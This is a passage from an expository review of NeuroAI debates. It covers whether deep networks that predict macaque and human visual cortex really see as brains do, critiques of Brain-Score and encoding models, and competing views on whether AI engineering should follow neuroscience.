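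Bowers and colleagues call the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry". One of their alternatives is JIM, a network that Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It recognises line drawings by their parts and the relations between them, and it accounts for people's sensitivity to those relations, which later networks lacked. JIM cannot process photographs, so Brain-Score cannot rank it. Goker Erdogan and Robert Jacobs compared models more directly, by testing how well they predict which unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes people judge to be alike. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network reached 64%, and a model that infers the three-dimensional shape from the image reached 87%.

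Andrew Lampinen distrusts models that explain only simplified tasks. His objection applies to JIM, because success with a few line drawings is weak evidence about how people recognise a dog in a cluttered room. Love and Mok make a similar complaint and call the laboratory findings "cognitive science trivia". Christopher Summerfield and Jessica Thompson object that a model of crowding, in which nearby shapes make an object harder to identify, usually does not explain filling-in, in which the brain covers gaps in what the eye receives. Bowers and colleagues answer that the standard networks explain neither.

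Lampinen worries that too many mechanisms can pass a narrow experiment, and Bowers has the same worry about benchmarks of uncontrolled photographs. A convincing model would have to pass both kinds of test. Tal Golan and 14 colleagues call for this in their commentary, asking for models that account for data from controlled experiments and from large sets of natural images. Bowers and colleagues accept natural images but insist that researchers also manipulate them, because otherwise nobody can tell what produced a good prediction.

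Golan and colleagues also describe neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain. A language cannot be false, so the failure of one network is little evidence against another. Bowers and colleagues reply, with some justification, that this answers a criticism nobody made. Many commentators accused them of wanting to abandon networks, but the first of the four approaches they recommend is to keep improving existing ones. If networks in general are only a language, then only a particular network can be the best model of vision, and supporters of the language defence still have to test that network.

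Op de Beeck and Bracci take a middle position. They agree that overall predictive power is not enough, but regard it as necessary. They also dispute the critics' history of the field, citing their own 2016 study with Jonas Kubilius, which varied shape and category independently to test a hypothesis by Biederman about which shape features matter. The networks were sensitive to many of those features, and Bowers and colleagues replicated the finding, which they had not expected. Op de Beeck and Bracci fear that a collection of small models, each built for one phenomenon, would never add up to a general account of vision.

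### Networks as tools and as other species

Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos distinguish between statistical tools and explanatory models. A tool only has to be useful, whereas an explanatory model has to get the relevant processes right. A network that predicts which image will excite a neuron is a good tool even if it works nothing like the brain, just as a regression can forecast house prices without describing how buyers decide. Wichmann and Geirhos consider deep networks valuable tools and promising, but not yet adequate, models of how people recognise objects. Under this distinction, the experiments in which researchers used networks to drive neurons in V4 are strong evidence that networks are good tools, and the dispute is about what else the experiments show.

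In 2021, Ben Lonnqvist, Alban Bornet, Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog proposed that researchers could study networks the way biologists compare species, treating them as a second kind of system that sees. Biologists don't expect one species to be an accurate model of another, and they learn from the differences. If a network recognises objects without sharing some human illusion, recognition does not require whatever causes the illusion.

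*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) makes a related proposal for language models. Engineers did not build them to explain the brain, but researchers can disturb them, or train them further on brain recordings, in ways that would be impossible with a person. Most of Bowers's criticisms do not apply to either proposal, because neither assumes that the network already works like a brain. Both treat a finding about the network as a hypothesis about people that still needs to be tested.

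### Prediction and explanation

The argument has since spread from vision networks to foundation models, which are large networks trained on a great deal of data and adapted to many uses. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that such models predict brain activity well but argue that this does not guarantee understanding. As Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2026), "you can't explain one black box with another black box". On their account, researchers would still have to connect the model's computations to the mechanisms that produce neural activity.

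A large network may lack the compactness that makes a theory useful for explaining things. The essay on neural foundation models in The Transmitter illustrates this with Newton's laws, which are compact enough that someone who knows them can explain to a child why pulling in your arms and legs on a spinning chair makes you spin faster. Wichmann and his fellow commentators warn, however, that nobody should trust an explanation that predicts nothing. Darwin's theory, which another commentator raised, is a partial exception because it explains a vast range of facts but makes few precise forecasts.

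The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told IBM that people still confuse AI systems' ability to predict with understanding. But he does not think his field needs to settle the philosophy first. In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists* (2026), he presents his position as a rebuttal of a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI, which he thinks gets matters backwards. In philosophy, quietists decline to take sides on a question because they think no answer would make a practical difference. A quietist could set aside whether a network "really is" a model of the brain and still care about which experiments it predicts. Quietism would not answer Bowers's complaint, because whether a score depends on a confound is an empirical question.

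The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on models trained on brain data, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink each released or began building one that year. In November 2026, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

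*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that the body matters for understanding the brain. A brain receives information only through its sense organs and acts only through muscles and other parts of the body. An animal's movements also determine what it senses next. A model fitted to data from people watching videos in a scanner leaves out most of this loop. How much that matters probably depends on what the model is for. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a picture shown for less than a tenth of a second is usually gone before they can look elsewhere. Leaving out the body therefore matters less for a model of that first glance than for a model of how someone searches a room.

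*Accepting the bitter lesson*, also in The Transmitter, takes the opposing view, arguing that larger models, more computing power and much more data will together uncover the principles of brain function. It calls for recordings in natural, uncontrolled environments. Bowers and colleagues object to relying on such data because many features of natural scenes vary together. More such data would improve the models' predictions without necessarily revealing which features those predictions depend on.

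### Results that could change minds

The camps disagree about standards, and they also predict different experimental results, including for unfamiliar objects. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam scanned people viewing objects they had never seen before, and no layer of any network they tested matched the brain activity well. Confounds in ordinary photographs would explain this, because they may not carry over to new objects. That explanation would be much harder to defend if a network fitted only to familiar objects came close to the noise ceiling on unfamiliar ones.

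Nicholas Baker and James Elder found that people rely heavily on the arrangement of an object's parts to recognize it, and that four well-known networks do not. DiCarlo and colleagues say that some networks come within the noise ceiling of the human data, and they planned to add the experiment to Brain-Score. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the addition, provided the benchmark scores the effect of changing the arrangement and not just overall accuracy.

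Researchers can also look for images on which the models themselves disagree. A test set cannot distinguish two networks that label every photograph in it identically, but an image that one labels a cat and the other a chair can. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the researchers behind the early RSA comparisons, discusses this strategy in Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Interventions on the brain are an even more demanding test, because a model that matches normal activity for the wrong reasons is likely to fail when someone silences part of the circuit. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested models of mouse cortex using optogenetics, which lets researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

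Bowers and colleagues name one result that would count in favour of networks. Faces are especially hard to recognise upside down, and on the usual view this is true even for people who are experts in another category, such as birds. Networks that learn equal numbers of faces and birds show inversion effects of similar size for both. Galit Yovel and colleagues suggest that even birdwatchers know faces better than birds, and that the extra practice explains the larger effect for faces. If people with equal expertise in both showed equal effects, Bowers and colleagues say, networks would have explained an important psychological finding. If faces still showed the larger effect, practice alone could not explain it.

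## Three views on whether AI research should follow the brain

Whether networks resemble brains is a separate question from whether engineers should imitate brains. Backpropagation trains nearly all prominent AI systems, yet it did not come directly from neuroscience, as Quanta Magazine notes, and neuroscientists have usually doubted that brains use it. A poor model of the brain can therefore be good AI, and some facts about the brain can be useless to engineers. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, gave an example in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. To rescale all its synapses together, a neuron probably has to send a signal to its nucleus and then molecules back out to the synapses. A programmer can rescale a unit's weights with a line of code, so copying the cell's machinery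 would gain nothing.

AI researchers hold three broad views on how far the brain should guide their work. Some see the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and as a guide to building it. Others expect engineering to develop independently of the brain. A third group will take ideas from any source but values an idea only once it improves a working system. Several prominent researchers hold parts of more than one view.

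### The brain as proof and guide

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues make one of the best-known cases for using neuroscience in AI research. They argue that engineers could build a learning system in a vast number of ways, and that probably very few of them lead to human-level intelligence. The human brain is the only existing proof that any of them does, so it makes sense to look at how it works.

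Hassabis and colleagues expect neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to support existing ones. If an algorithm performed worse than hoped, they would see a reason to work harder on it if neuroscientists then found that it was central to the brain. They do not want engineers to copy the brain's parts. In Marr's terms, they care about the computational and algorithmic levels and much less about implementation.

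In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including James DiCarlo and Marblestone, proposed that AI research aim to match animals' behaviour. A system would pass their "embodied Turing test" if its behaviour, in a robot or a simulation, were indistinguishable from the animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would work through a series of such tests, on species from worms and flies to rodents and primates.

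The test is based on an evolutionary argument. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and, on this account, depends on those older skills. Zador and colleagues therefore predicted that matching animals would take most of the work of building general AI, and that getting from there to human-level intelligence would take considerably less.

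AI has so far developed abstract skills before physical ones. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, acknowledge that language models write working software and solve open problems in mathematics, while no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. This is good evidence that a system trained on human text can become skilled at abstract work without first matching a squirrel's physical skills. It doesn't show whether robots need ideas from neuroscience.

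The 2026 paper names three gaps that more data and computing power alone are unlikely to close. AI handles the physical world badly, most systems stop learning when training ends, and training takes enormous amounts of energy and data. The paper's figure for training a frontier language model is about 50 gigawatt-hours, which is enough energy to run a 20-watt brain for about 285,000 years. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage because engineers train a model once for everyone who uses it, and because a newborn's brain benefits from an evolutionary history whose energy use the figure leaves out.

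If larger systems closed these gaps without new ideas from neuroscience, the case for following the brain would be much weaker. But people might disagree about whether neuroscience deserved some of the credit. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has already produced controllers that race drones at champion level. Supporters of general learning methods can count this as a success for their approach, while Hassabis and colleagues trace reinforcement learning to research on animals.

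The embodied Turing test would not settle the question either, because it judges only behaviour. A robot squirrel with nothing brain-like inside could pass, and its success would count against the approach that the test's proposers recommend. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) calls for a stricter test that also compares internal representations. That test suits someone who wants a model of the brain, but an engineer whose robot works has little reason to care about failing it.

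Marblestone proposes, more specifically, studying what trains the brain. Training a network means reducing a loss function, a measure of its error, and AI researchers tend to choose simple ones, such as how badly a model predicts the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many loss functions, for different brain areas and different stages of development. His example, drawn from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is an innate circuit that makes people flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Other brain areas learn to predict the flinch. Because these areas can use whatever the person knows, they come to respond even when someone only tells the person that there is a spider on their back.

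This idea would gain support if AI systems trained with several such signals needed much less data than systems trained only to predict. Marblestone told Patel that he makes no strong claim that language models need these signals to reach general intelligence.

### Engineering on its own terms

AI researchers most often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) for the opposite approach. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI history that general methods that use growing computing power are the most effective in the long run. Many chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held researchers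 back.

The argument depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. If the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years, it buys ten times as much in under seven. A design trick that is worth a tenfold increase in computing power but helps only small systems would therefore lose its lead in less than seven years, while one that made systems of every size ten times as efficient would keep its value. Sutton's history is a warning against the first kind of trick. Engineers have to find out which kind an idea from the brain is.

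In his essay, Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", such as ready-made ideas of space and objects. He thinks engineers should build in only the methods that can discover them. His argument is not against neuroscience, since a learning rule taken from the brain could be such a method. He also accepts convolution, a design that came partly from research on the visual cortex.

According to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, Sutton also considers today's language models a dead end because they cannot learn on the job as animals do. He takes his goal from animals, though not his design for reaching it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes that goal as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, the same power the brain uses.

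In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, distinguishes AI from animals more sharply. He points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It cannot have learned this from scratch, so evolution must have supplied much of the ability. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the result as a ghost, an imperfect replica of what people have written, rather than an animal.

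Patel objected that evolution and this kind of training supply different things. The human genome's three billion letters carry at most six billion bits, far too few to specify each of a brain's many trillions of connections. Evolution seems to have supplied more a way of learning than a store of knowledge. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy largely agreed, adding that training on text also produces algorithms for solving problems and that the knowledge that comes with them may hold models back.

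Karpathy is very hesitant to take inspiration from brains because they came from a process that engineers are not running. But he thinks language-model agents lack several powerful ideas that engineers could adapt from animals, and he gives a double-digit percentage chance that he is wrong.

One of the missing abilities is learning after training. An agent can keep notes in a text file and read them before its next task. Karpathy sees such notes as a possible way to learn, in which the text changes instead of the weights. Zador and colleagues call external memory a workaround because the model's own knowledge stays the same. Engineers can test whether an agent with good notes keeps improving over months, as a doctor does with experience, without first deciding whether note-taking counts as learning.

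People who want AI engineering to develop independently of neuroscience expect advances to come from data, computing power and methods that use both. A brain-derived design whose advantage lasted as systems grew would be evidence against their view. So would a long plateau that ended only when engineers borrowed a mechanism from biology.

### What aircraft owe to birds

Karpathy suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. The comparison is an old one in AI. Planes fly without flapping, so machines may be intelligent without working like brains. One AI lab has named itself Flapping Airplanes. It raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing power, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

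Birds and aeroplanes share a theory of flight. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing's area and C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. Feathers and metal do not appear in the formula. With the other terms fixed, doubling the speed quadruples the lift of a gull's wing or an airliner's.

Engineers can therefore measure an animal and a machine on the same scale. Li (2026), in *Flying fish-inspired aircraft with foldable pectoral fins and pelvic fins*, describes a 270-gram aircraft that keeps the fish's arrangement of fins but uses carbon-fibre ribs. In tests at ten metres per second, it produced about 5.6 times as much lift as drag, enough to glide about 5.6 metres forward for each metre of height it lost. Li reports that the aircraft outperforms the living fish aerodynamically. Theory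 helped show which of the fish's features were worth keeping.

Even with such a theory, engineers still learn from animals. The BIRD Lab at the University of California, Davis, studies which features of birds are useful in machines, and says that aircraft designers have yet to achieve many of the desirable ones. *A flapping robot swims and flies like a diving bird* (sUAS News, 2026) describes a robot that engineers designed to help scientists study how diving birds move through air and water.

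Researchers disagree about whether intelligence has a comparable theory. In their 2022 proposal, Zador and colleagues assume that studying neural computation will reveal the basic ingredients of intelligence. Marblestone thinks researchers can describe both brains and artificial neural networks by their architecture, learning rule, starting state and loss functions. He also cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who considers such concepts made up and wants neuroscientists to find the brain's own. Karpathy doubts that a single algorithm for learning everything exists. In *The space of minds* (2025), he describes animal intelligence as a small region in a large space of possible intelligences.

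AI does have scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used in training. They help engineers plan larger models but don't identify which features of a brain matter. Without a theory that identifies them, nobody can say whether sleep, for example, is something AI should copy, like a bird's wings, or can leave out, like its feathers. The aircraft comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI must copy the brain, but it gives no reason to think that copying wouldn't help.

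### Letting engineering tests decide

If no theory can pick out the useful features in advance, engineers can try features and see which ones work. Hassabis and colleagues accept this standard for finished systems, writing that "what works is ultimately all that matters". But they count an algorithm's presence in the brain as strong support for it even before it works in a machine, whereas a strict experimentalist would give it no credit until then.

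Srikanth Ramaswamy, who leads the neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, comes close to this approach in practice. Quanta Magazine describes preliminary work in which his team made artificial neurons fire at different rates and found that their systems learned better. The team has also proposed imitating neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how brain circuits behave over seconds to minutes, to help networks keep learning, though this was still a theory when Quanta described it. Ramaswamy expects biological detail to help greatly with reasoning, but he says researchers must identify how much detail is useful.

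On the strict version of this view, advances can come from any field, and an idea from the brain is no more likely to work than an equally developed idea from elsewhere. A complete record of attempts could refute this claim. If 20% of brain-derived ideas succeeded and only 5% of others did, a lab should favour the brain-derived ones before testing them. A list of famous successes is not enough, because it leaves out the failures.

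Engineering tests can also lead researchers to reject a good idea too early. The perceptron, a learning machine that the US Navy unveiled in 1958, went out of favour partly because computers were too weak to take it further. Researchers did not train networks with dozens or hundreds of layers until the 2010s. Neural networks would have performed disappointingly in a fair test in 1965, but nearly all of today's AI is based on them.

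### Ideas, evidence and forecasts

Researchers use analogies with the brain as a source of ideas, as evidence and as a basis for forecasts. An analogy can be a good source of ideas even when it is wrong. The historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's picture of the nervous system "complete rubbish", but it still led to artificial neural networks.

Using the analogy as evidence requires more justification. Neuroscientists have found dopamine signals that resemble temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton developed in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions. The match supports the idea that the method can be part of an intelligent system, but it does not show that the method is best for a computer, because brains work under different limits. Neurons are slow and have little energy available, and nobody can copy one brain's connections into another.

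Some forecasters go further still and treat resemblance to the brain as a sign of which systems will succeed, or when. Some of them use the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, while Marblestone compares the design of AI systems with the brain's. He expects transformative AI in roughly ten years, partly because language models seem to him "weirdly different" from brains. He would have been more confident in his picture of intelligence if the abilities of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had come from systems like AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, rather than from language models. He concedes that the language models' results look good and says he holds his forecast loosely.

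## Does predicting visual cortex show that a network sees as the brain does?

Researchers have compared networks with brains more thoroughly in vision than in any other area. The comparisons leave little doubt that networks and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) respond to some of the same things in a picture. They are much weaker evidence that networks and brains see in the same way, partly because a language model given only captions of the pictures can predict much of the same brain activity.

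### Better networks without better scores

In the 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues, networks that sorted images more accurately also predicted IT more accurately. In 2023, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this trend had reversed. For 104 networks from Brain-Score, they compared accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with how well each network predicted three sets of IT recordings. In all three sets, predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose.

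The Brain-Score recordings used grey-scale pictures, many of them computer-rendered, which might have disadvantaged networks trained on colour photographs. Linsley and colleagues therefore used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed colour photographs. Each monkey looked at a fixed dot while a photograph appeared in many positions, so the experimenters could map which parts of the photograph excited each neuron.

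The trend held across 135 networks. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as one with 84.9% accuracy. Transformers showed the same trade-off, as did networks that learned without labels and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The maps showed a possible reason for the trade-off. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

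These recordings cover only 95 neurons, all from regions that respond to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 photographs. But Mineault cites two later papers, both from 2025, with similar findings. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that networks with an accuracy above about 70% explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and agree less with human judgements. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on more data keeps bringing networks' behaviour closer to people's, while the match to neurons levels off. The two papers seem to disagree about behaviour, but both found that the match to neurons has stopped improving.

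The stall may be limited to vision. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), who also consider hearing and language, write in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that brain scores have risen steadily over the past five years.

Linsley and colleagues broke the trade-off by changing what networks learn. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that help to identify the object in it. The researchers then trained six networks on ImageNet with an extra penalty for relying on parts of the picture that people had not marked. The training used no brain recordings, yet the six networks predicted IT significantly better than the best ordinary network. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a reply to Bowers and colleagues, Linsley and Serre attributed the mismatch to training data and objectives rather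 than to architecture.

This result is some evidence that the scores measure something real, because the networks scored higher once they relied on the same parts of a picture as people do. But ClickMe players mostly identified animals by their faces, and the recorded neurons all came from face regions. The networks might have predicted these neurons better just because they had learned to rely on faces.

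### Backgrounds, captions and steered networks

One of the main Brain-Score datasets contains monkey IT responses to 3,200 pictures of objects on random backgrounds. Because the backgrounds are unrelated to the objects, a regression cannot use them to guess the object, but it can use them to predict how the background itself affects a neuron. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, measured how much of the score comes from predicting these background effects. They found 168 pairs of held-out pictures that showed the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. Giving four networks the other picture in each pair, instead of the one the monkey had seen, cut the variance they explained by more than half.

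Brain-Score's designers intended the score to reflect object recognition, and this experiment shows that much of it does not. The experiment does not show whether the networks differ from IT, because if IT neurons respond to backgrounds, even a perfect copy of IT would predict their responses badly when shown the wrong background. A useful control would be to predict one monkey's responses from those of a second monkey that saw the swapped pictures. If the accuracy of that prediction also fell by half, the networks would have behaved as a brain does.

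A model can also score well without receiving the picture. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues used 1,000 photographs that four people and six macaques had viewed. They gave vision networks the photographs and gave language models only five human-written captions per photograph. Then they fitted encoding models to both.

| Brain region | Vision networks | Language models reading captions |
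|---|---|---|
| High-level visual cortex, human | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| IT, macaque | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Early visual cortex, human | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| V1, macaque (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

The language models scored about three quarters as high as the vision networks at predicting activity in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Macaques have no language, so Conwell and colleagues reject some researchers' view that similar results in people are a sign that language shapes human vision. They propose that captions reflect the same regularities of the visual world that vision networks learn from pixels.

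People wrote the captions after looking at the photographs, so human vision had already found the objects. The language models contributed a good description of what was there, and that is enough to predict a large part of IT activity. An encoding model's success in IT is therefore weak evidence about how a network gets from pixels to objects. However, the low scores in V1 show that a regression on language-model features cannot predict just any neuron.

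A third experiment changed a single network's score while barely changing its answers. In a large network, many combinations of small weight changes have little effect on the output. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly finds such combinations, takes a small step along them and corrects any drift in the output. The steps can be chosen to also raise or lower another quantity, which in this experiment was the network's ability to predict IT.

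Researchers started with the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural ranking and pushed its score for inferior temporal (IT) cortex down to 0.618 and up to 0.719. The score is a noise-corrected correlation, so this range corresponds to about 38% to 52% of the variance. The network's labels stayed the same for at least 94% of images. The scores of seven different architectures, measured the same way, differed by only 0.074, compared with 0.101 for this one network.

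The comparison is not entirely fair, because the steering used some of the same recordings as the score. On recording sites and images that the method had never used, the range shrank to 0.039, about half the spread among architectures. But that is still large enough to affect a ranking in which the leaders are close together. If two networks differ by a few hundredths, the difference may be due to where training stopped rather than to one architecture being more like the brain.

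### Why rich features fit so well

An encoding model gives every network unit a weight, so it can predict the responses of neurons that respond to something the network does not represent. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes for any round object and none for anything else. The network has no unit for roundness, but unit A detects orange peel and unit B detects the fuzz of a tennis ball. On photographs of oranges, tennis balls, bricks and planks, 10A + 10B predicts the neuron's response perfectly. It also works on new photographs of the same kinds of objects, so testing on held-out images does not reveal the problem. A photograph of a brick covered in orange peel would reveal it, because the model would predict ten spikes and the neuron would fire none.

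If the network also has a unit for the stitching on a football, the regression can cover footballs too. The more varied the network's features are, the more neurons some weighted sum of them can imitate. Researchers measure this variety by effective dimensionality, which is commonly defined as

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is the variance of the network's activity along one of its independent dimensions. If three dimensions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, D is 100/66, or about 1.5, because the network varies mostly along one of them. If the three variances are equal, D is 3.

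Elmoznino and Bonner linked this quantity to better predictions of visual cortex, a finding that critics and supporters of networks each take as support for their own view. One way to test how far a flexible fit can mislead is to simulate a case where the right answer is known.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with human judgements instead of neurons. In the task, people see three photographs and choose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million such choices. They then used one network to generate artificial choices, with as much inconsistency as real people show, and fitted a fresh regression for each of the 20 networks to those choices. They checked whether the network that had generated the choices predicted them best. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. With enough data the method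 did far better than that, but its accuracy levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices.

So in more than a fifth of cases, the wrong network predicted the data best. The errors were systematic, with some networks tending to score highest on data that others had produced. Avitan and Golan traced them mainly to the regression, which distorts how each network arranges the images, and also to the effective dimensionality of the features after fitting. The 80% figure does not apply to Brain-Score, because realistic noise in neural recordings is harder to simulate. But Brain-Score uses the same sort of flexible fit with only a few thousand images, so there is little reason to expect it to identify the right network more reliably.

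### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model tests whether a network contains what the neurons represent, but it does not penalise the network for containing much more. Suppose a brain represents shape and size, while a network represents shape, size and eight kinds of background texture. The network would predict the brain perfectly, even though the brain could predict only two of the network's ten features.

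Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the regression to look for features that networks have and IT lacks. They used the responses of neurons in macaque IT to predict the activity of each unit in a network. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict. Predictions between two monkeys' neurons worked equally well in both directions, so the method does not always produce an asymmetry. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks represent things that IT does not.

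Electrodes record only a small sample of IT's neurons, whereas researchers can read every unit of a network. A larger sample of neurons might predict some of the units that the current sample fails to predict. The comparison between monkeys does not fully rule this out, because electrodes sample both animals sparsely. But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the reverse score also depends on how engineers trained the network.

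Adversarial training is the clearest example. It trains a network to correctly label images that have been altered to make it mislabel them, often too slightly for a person to notice. Mineault reports that networks trained this way have higher reverse predictivity, and suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features, which work on their training images but generalise badly. Adversarial training would remove some of these, leaving a larger share of features that the brain also has.

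Linsley and colleagues had found that adversarial training made no difference to how well networks predict IT. If both results hold, the standard score fails to detect a real improvement. A regression can give brittle features a weight near zero, so removing them changes little in the forward direction, whereas every unit counts toward the score in the reverse direction.

Muzellec and Kar also sort the units by whether IT responses can predict them. Only the predictable units are relevant to behaviour and generalise across species. This makes it less likely that the unpredictable units reflect a sophisticated part of vision that the recordings missed.

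Mineault connects the asymmetry to a trade-off between how much a visual code can represent and how stable it is. In a 2019 study of mouse V1, Stringer and colleagues ordered the dimensions of neural activity by variance and found that the variance falls roughly as 1/n, so the tenth dimension carries about a tenth of the variance of the first. A slower decline would let tiny changes in an image cause abrupt changes in the response, while a faster one would reduce how much the code could represent. A 2022 study found a similar rate in macaque V1. Mineault argues that brains and artificial networks make this trade-off differently.

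### A small shared core

In 2025 Chen and Bonner reported a seemingly opposite result. They found that networks and brains share a small number of universal dimensions, which also recur across networks with different architectures and random starting weights. Mineault thinks both results can be true because the methods count dimensions differently. Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to dimensions with high variance, and a network can have many more dimensions that each vary only a little.

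In a hypothetical network of ten units, two vary strongly from image to image, with a variance of 45 each, and match something in the brain. The other eight have a variance of 1.25 each and match nothing. The matching units carry 90% of the total variance, so a method that weights units by variance gives an almost complete match. A method that scores each unit separately and averages the scores gives a much lower result, with only 20% of the network predicted from the brain.

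*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) provides further evidence for a shared core. The study broke down the pattern of similarities between objects in each of 162 vision networks into a small set of dimensions, then counted how often each dimension reappeared in other networks. The common dimensions were easier to interpret and had more to do with what the objects were. Networks with more of these dimensions also predicted macaque IT and human similarity judgements better.

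This supports the idea that what networks have in common is also what they share with brains. The finding fits less well with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that networks converge as they learn from larger and more diverse data. Neither the networks' size, their performance nor their training data explained why the common dimensions emerged.

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, have also questioned how far networks converge. They show that standard measures of similarity rise with the networks' width and depth, even when the networks' representations are no more alike. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still tended to share close neighbours. For example, two networks might both place a beagle next to a terrier but place dogs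 at different distances from lorries.

Even if networks really do converge on a particular representation, that would not show that vision requires it. Huang and colleagues used their steering method to push an image classifier's internal representations as far as possible from their starting point. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the arrangement of images inside the network ended up less like the original than an untrained network's arrangement is. Random changes that lowered accuracy by as much left the arrangement almost intact, so the lost accuracy does not explain the result.

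This counts against a simple version of Cao and Yamins's argument that hard tasks have few solutions. Many representations solve the task, and Huang and colleagues suggest that networks may resemble each other because the standard training method reaches only a narrow subset of them. If so, a brain that learns differently need not arrive at a representation in that subset. But they also found some support for the argument. When they trained small networks to distinguish more categories, the weights could change in fewer ways without altering the output.

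Some evidence for a core that networks share with human brains comes from newer systems. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, tested three models that process video, sound and text together. They separated the models' activity into many distinct features and found that removing a small subset weakened predictions of brain activity in all three. Removing useful predictors is bound to weaken a prediction, so the subset's small size is more informative than the weakening itself.

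### Stricter tests

Several groups have proposed better ways to measure the match between networks and brains. One is to use the match between two brains as the standard, instead of a perfect score. The neuroscientist Aran Nayebi and his colleagues do this in their proposed NeuroAI Turing Test, which compares internal representations as well as behaviour. A network would pass if it were as close to an animal's brain as other animals' brains are. The host of a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) explains that by "representation" Nayebi means only the activity of a population of neurons or units.

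How good a network's score is depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a network explains 50% of the explainable variance in one monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The network predicts nearly as well as a second brain if another monkey's neurons explain 55%, but much worse if they explain 90%. To exclude networks with many features the neurons lack, researchers would also have to test how well the neurons predict the network's units, as Muzellec and Kar did.

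Different people's brain responses seem to match closely even without reweighting features. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* describes a method that learns a separate code from each person's fMRI data and then translates one person's code into another's by rotation alone. A rotation preserves every distance, so it cannot strengthen some features and suppress others as a regression does. The nine networks that Storrs and colleagues compared with human IT needed such reweighting. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because the rotation links codes that an algorithm had already extracted from the scans.

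Any such percentage also depends on the noise ceiling, which researchers have to estimate. If they average n repeats of each picture, the highest correlation a model can reach is

c = √(S / (S + N/n))

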